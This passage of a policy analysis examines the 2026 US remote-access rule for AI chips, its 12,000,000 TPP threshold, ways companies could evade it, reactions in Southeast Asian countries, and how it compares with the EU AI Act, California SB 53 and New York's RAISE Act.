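The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users. The government reasons that these don't pose the same threat. But the bill for computing looks the same whatever the chips do, so applying the exemption requires someone to check how they are used. The United States has therefore written a rule that depends partly on usage monitoring without specifying how to do it.

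### How much is 12,000,000 TPP?

At 15,800 TPP per chip, the threshold is equal to about 760 H100s. At 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent utilisation, they would do about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, so

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds ≈ 380 days

A single customer just under the threshold would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so it is no competitor to the leading American developers. But it could perform 10^23 operations, more than it took to train the protein model AlphaFold 2, in less than four days.

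Because TPP measures speed, the threshold doesn't loosen as chips get faster. A buyer of chips twice as fast can have only half as many. But like any fixed threshold, it loosens as developers find more efficient methods, so US officials will have to lower it.

The threshold also limits capacity at any one time, not total use. A customer that uses 700 H100s for two years can do about 1.8 × 10^25 operations without the provider needing a licence.

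Renting from several providers is a bigger problem. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres with different owners. That would be 7,500 chips, enough for 10^25 operations in about 39 days if they could all work on one model. Training one model across all ten sites would probably require the sort of connection that turns them into linked data centres, although the ten owners might not know about one another. Serving a finished model to users is easier to split up and needs no such connection. This may be why the research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models at home and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

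### Objections to the new rule

American lawyers have objected mainly to how the rule treats past conduct. Morrison Foerster calls some of its statements about earlier data centres that served Chinese companies "contestable". If BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions meant that renting out computing power was legal, it is awkward for the government to suggest afterwards that some of those arrangements were illegal. A court might also ask whether export law lets BIS regulate a service. Congress could settle this by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. Nanos and colleagues still listed it as forthcoming legislation in December. The Chip Security Act, also still a bill, deals with chips' location, so neither bill would replace the other.

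Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster advises them to focus on the threshold and on how to add up linked sites. It also suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Separating them would make compliance easier and would also make those computers much easier for an inspector to count.

The rule took effect before anyone could comment because it is an "interim final rule", a form that agencies often reserve for emergencies. A long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and buyers time to stockpile. But operators had to comply with the licence requirement for new purchases at once, while the details were still open. A regional head of the data centre company Digital Realty pointed out that the rule was still only interim in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*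 (Ang, 2026), which collected reactions in the region.

The five countries have reacted differently. Singapore's government said it doesn't condone companies using the country to get around other countries' laws. A Thai vice minister said Thailand was prepared and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia is reviewing the rule. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local office, which no American agency could have done by itself. The raid was part of an inquiry requested by the FBI, and the officials found server racks with no processors in them.

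Malaysia has the most at stake, with nearly $100 billion invested in its data centres since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. Malaysia has therefore asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

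That request seriously weakens the claim that weak states can always fall back on border controls. All of those chips had to enter Malaysia, but customs officers presumably recorded most of them as servers or computer parts, and did not record what a chip regulator needs to know. Nvidia and its American regulator are better placed than Malaysia to name the buyers, or at least the first ones. A list from the United States would be a useful third-party report, but it would leave out later buyers and anyone renting the chips.

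Malaysia also limits which American conditions it will accept. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim agrees to conditions for American companies but rejects any that would prevent Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. Anwar was talking mostly about chips made in Malaysia, not chips imported for data centres. Still, the United States has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements, and a government that wants both American and Chinese investment has reasons to do no more than it must.

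### Laws that ask the developer

The European Union and two American states have taken the opposite approach and regulate training runs directly.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

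California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, uses the same compute threshold.

| Rule | What triggers it | Equivalent in H100s | Who has to know | Status in December 2026 |
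|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule | 12,000,000 TPP for companies from China and other listed places | 760 at any one time | chip seller or data centre | in force since 19 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP of training | 2,900 for 100 days | developer | in force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations of training | 29,000 for 100 days | developer | in force since January 2026 |
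| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations of training | 29,000 for 100 days | developer | due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The last three rows are the equivalent of self-reported income. None of these laws requires cloud providers to report chip-hours that a regulator could compare with the developer's figure. Danish taxpayers hid 37 percent of such income. That rate probably doesn't apply to AI developers, who are few, well known, and employ many people who would notice a false report. Outsiders also estimate the size of well-known training runs from public information.

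Developers also have little to gain from lying, because compliance mostly means writing documents that the largest companies already write. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small, though, at less than 1 percent of the $140 million it would cost to rent the chips for the run. A future law that banned runs above a certain size would make lying far more tempting, so honest reporting under today's laws is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a ban. Similarly, Chinese importers hardly cheated until the tax rate was high enough to make it worthwhile.

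A law based on declarations has a clear advantage over export controls. It requires developers to report the training run, which is closer to what the regulator cares about, and it applies even to developers whose chips never cross a border.

### Most of the chips are at home

Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States. When Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Virginia, there is no export for BIS to license. The remote-access rule applies to overseas data centres, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside it.

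The federal government tried to fill part of this gap. President Biden's 2023 executive order led BIS to propose, in September 2024, that American companies report every quarter on any planned training run above 10^26 operations. Owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second would also have had to report. That is roughly 100,000 H100s at their full 16-bit speed, or about 130 times the computing power at which a Chinese company's provider now needs a licence. BIS had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

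So the United States has enough ways to ask its own developers what they train, and it started asking but then stopped. In terms of the tax comparison, it looks more like a strong state that has decided not to tax incomes at home than like a weak one.

The gap hardly matters if the aim is to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones. But export controls leave out most of the world's computing power and nearly all the leading developers, which is a problem for a government worried that a developer of any nationality will train a dangerous model. California's law covers some of those developers, but it relies entirely on their own declarations.

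### Who would do the checking

BIS had about $191 million in total in fiscal year 2025, and enforcement gets only about $55 million a year, according to CNAS. In 2023 BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Malaysia alone has approved 117 data centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Not every project will have restricted chips, but somebody has to find out which do. An officer who visited one project a week would need more than two years to see them all, and by then the tenants in the first ones might have changed.

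The $450 million requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027 would more than double its budget. But BIS faces constraints besides money. The November rule creates a new kind of work, since officials will have to judge who really controls a company and whether ten data centres operate as one.

It is also odd that BIS didn't write the rule it now has to enforce. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen this happen before. The White House may just have been in a hurry after the Megaspeed scandal. Or it may not have trusted BIS to do the job, in which case it is strange to leave BIS in charge of the licences.

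The regulators who rely on declarations aren't obviously better off. The European Commission's AI Office has reported more than 125 staff, but they also support research, promote AI in industry and oversee the rest of the AI Act. California's emergency services office receives incident reports, and the state's attorney general can sue. New York is setting up an office inside its financial regulator. None of them has published much about how it would determine a training run's size if it doubted the developer's figure.

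These budgets can't be compared directly, because the agencies do different jobs. Reading a developer's report and counting chips in a spreadsheet from Nvidia both cost little. The expensive part of either approach is sending people to check when the numbers seem wrong, and none of the agencies has many people who can do that.

### Early effects

SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. If that is right, the rule changed behaviour before BIS had decided any cases under the February deadline. But a delayed contract may still go ahead with a licence, so the figure could shrink a lot.

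Some of the damage also came before the rule took effect. On 13 November, six days earlier, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to banking executives, about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled. Lenders were reacting to the Megaspeed investigation and to rumours of new controls. A simple comparison of Malaysian investment in October and December would therefore overstate the damage caused by the rule.

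A better test would track a few figures through 2027. If the rule works, Chinese companies should rent fewer chips abroad, and data centres that relied on them should have empty capacity or new customers. If Chinese demand moves elsewhere, the black-market premium should rise, and so should the number of customers just below 760 H100s. BIS could check providers' customer lists for this kind of clustering, which revealed tax evasion in Pakistan, but only if it also collects data on customers below the threshold.

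The older rules are not much easier to evaluate. BIS changed the main test for restricted chips after a year, abandoned the Diffusion Rule before it applied and reversed its policy on some sales to China in January 2026. Over the same period, demand for AI chips grew rapidly and China invested in its own chip makers, partly for reasons unrelated to American policy. Cagé and Gadenne could give countries ten years to replace lost tariff revenue before counting them as failures, but no American chip rule has lasted even five years without a major change.
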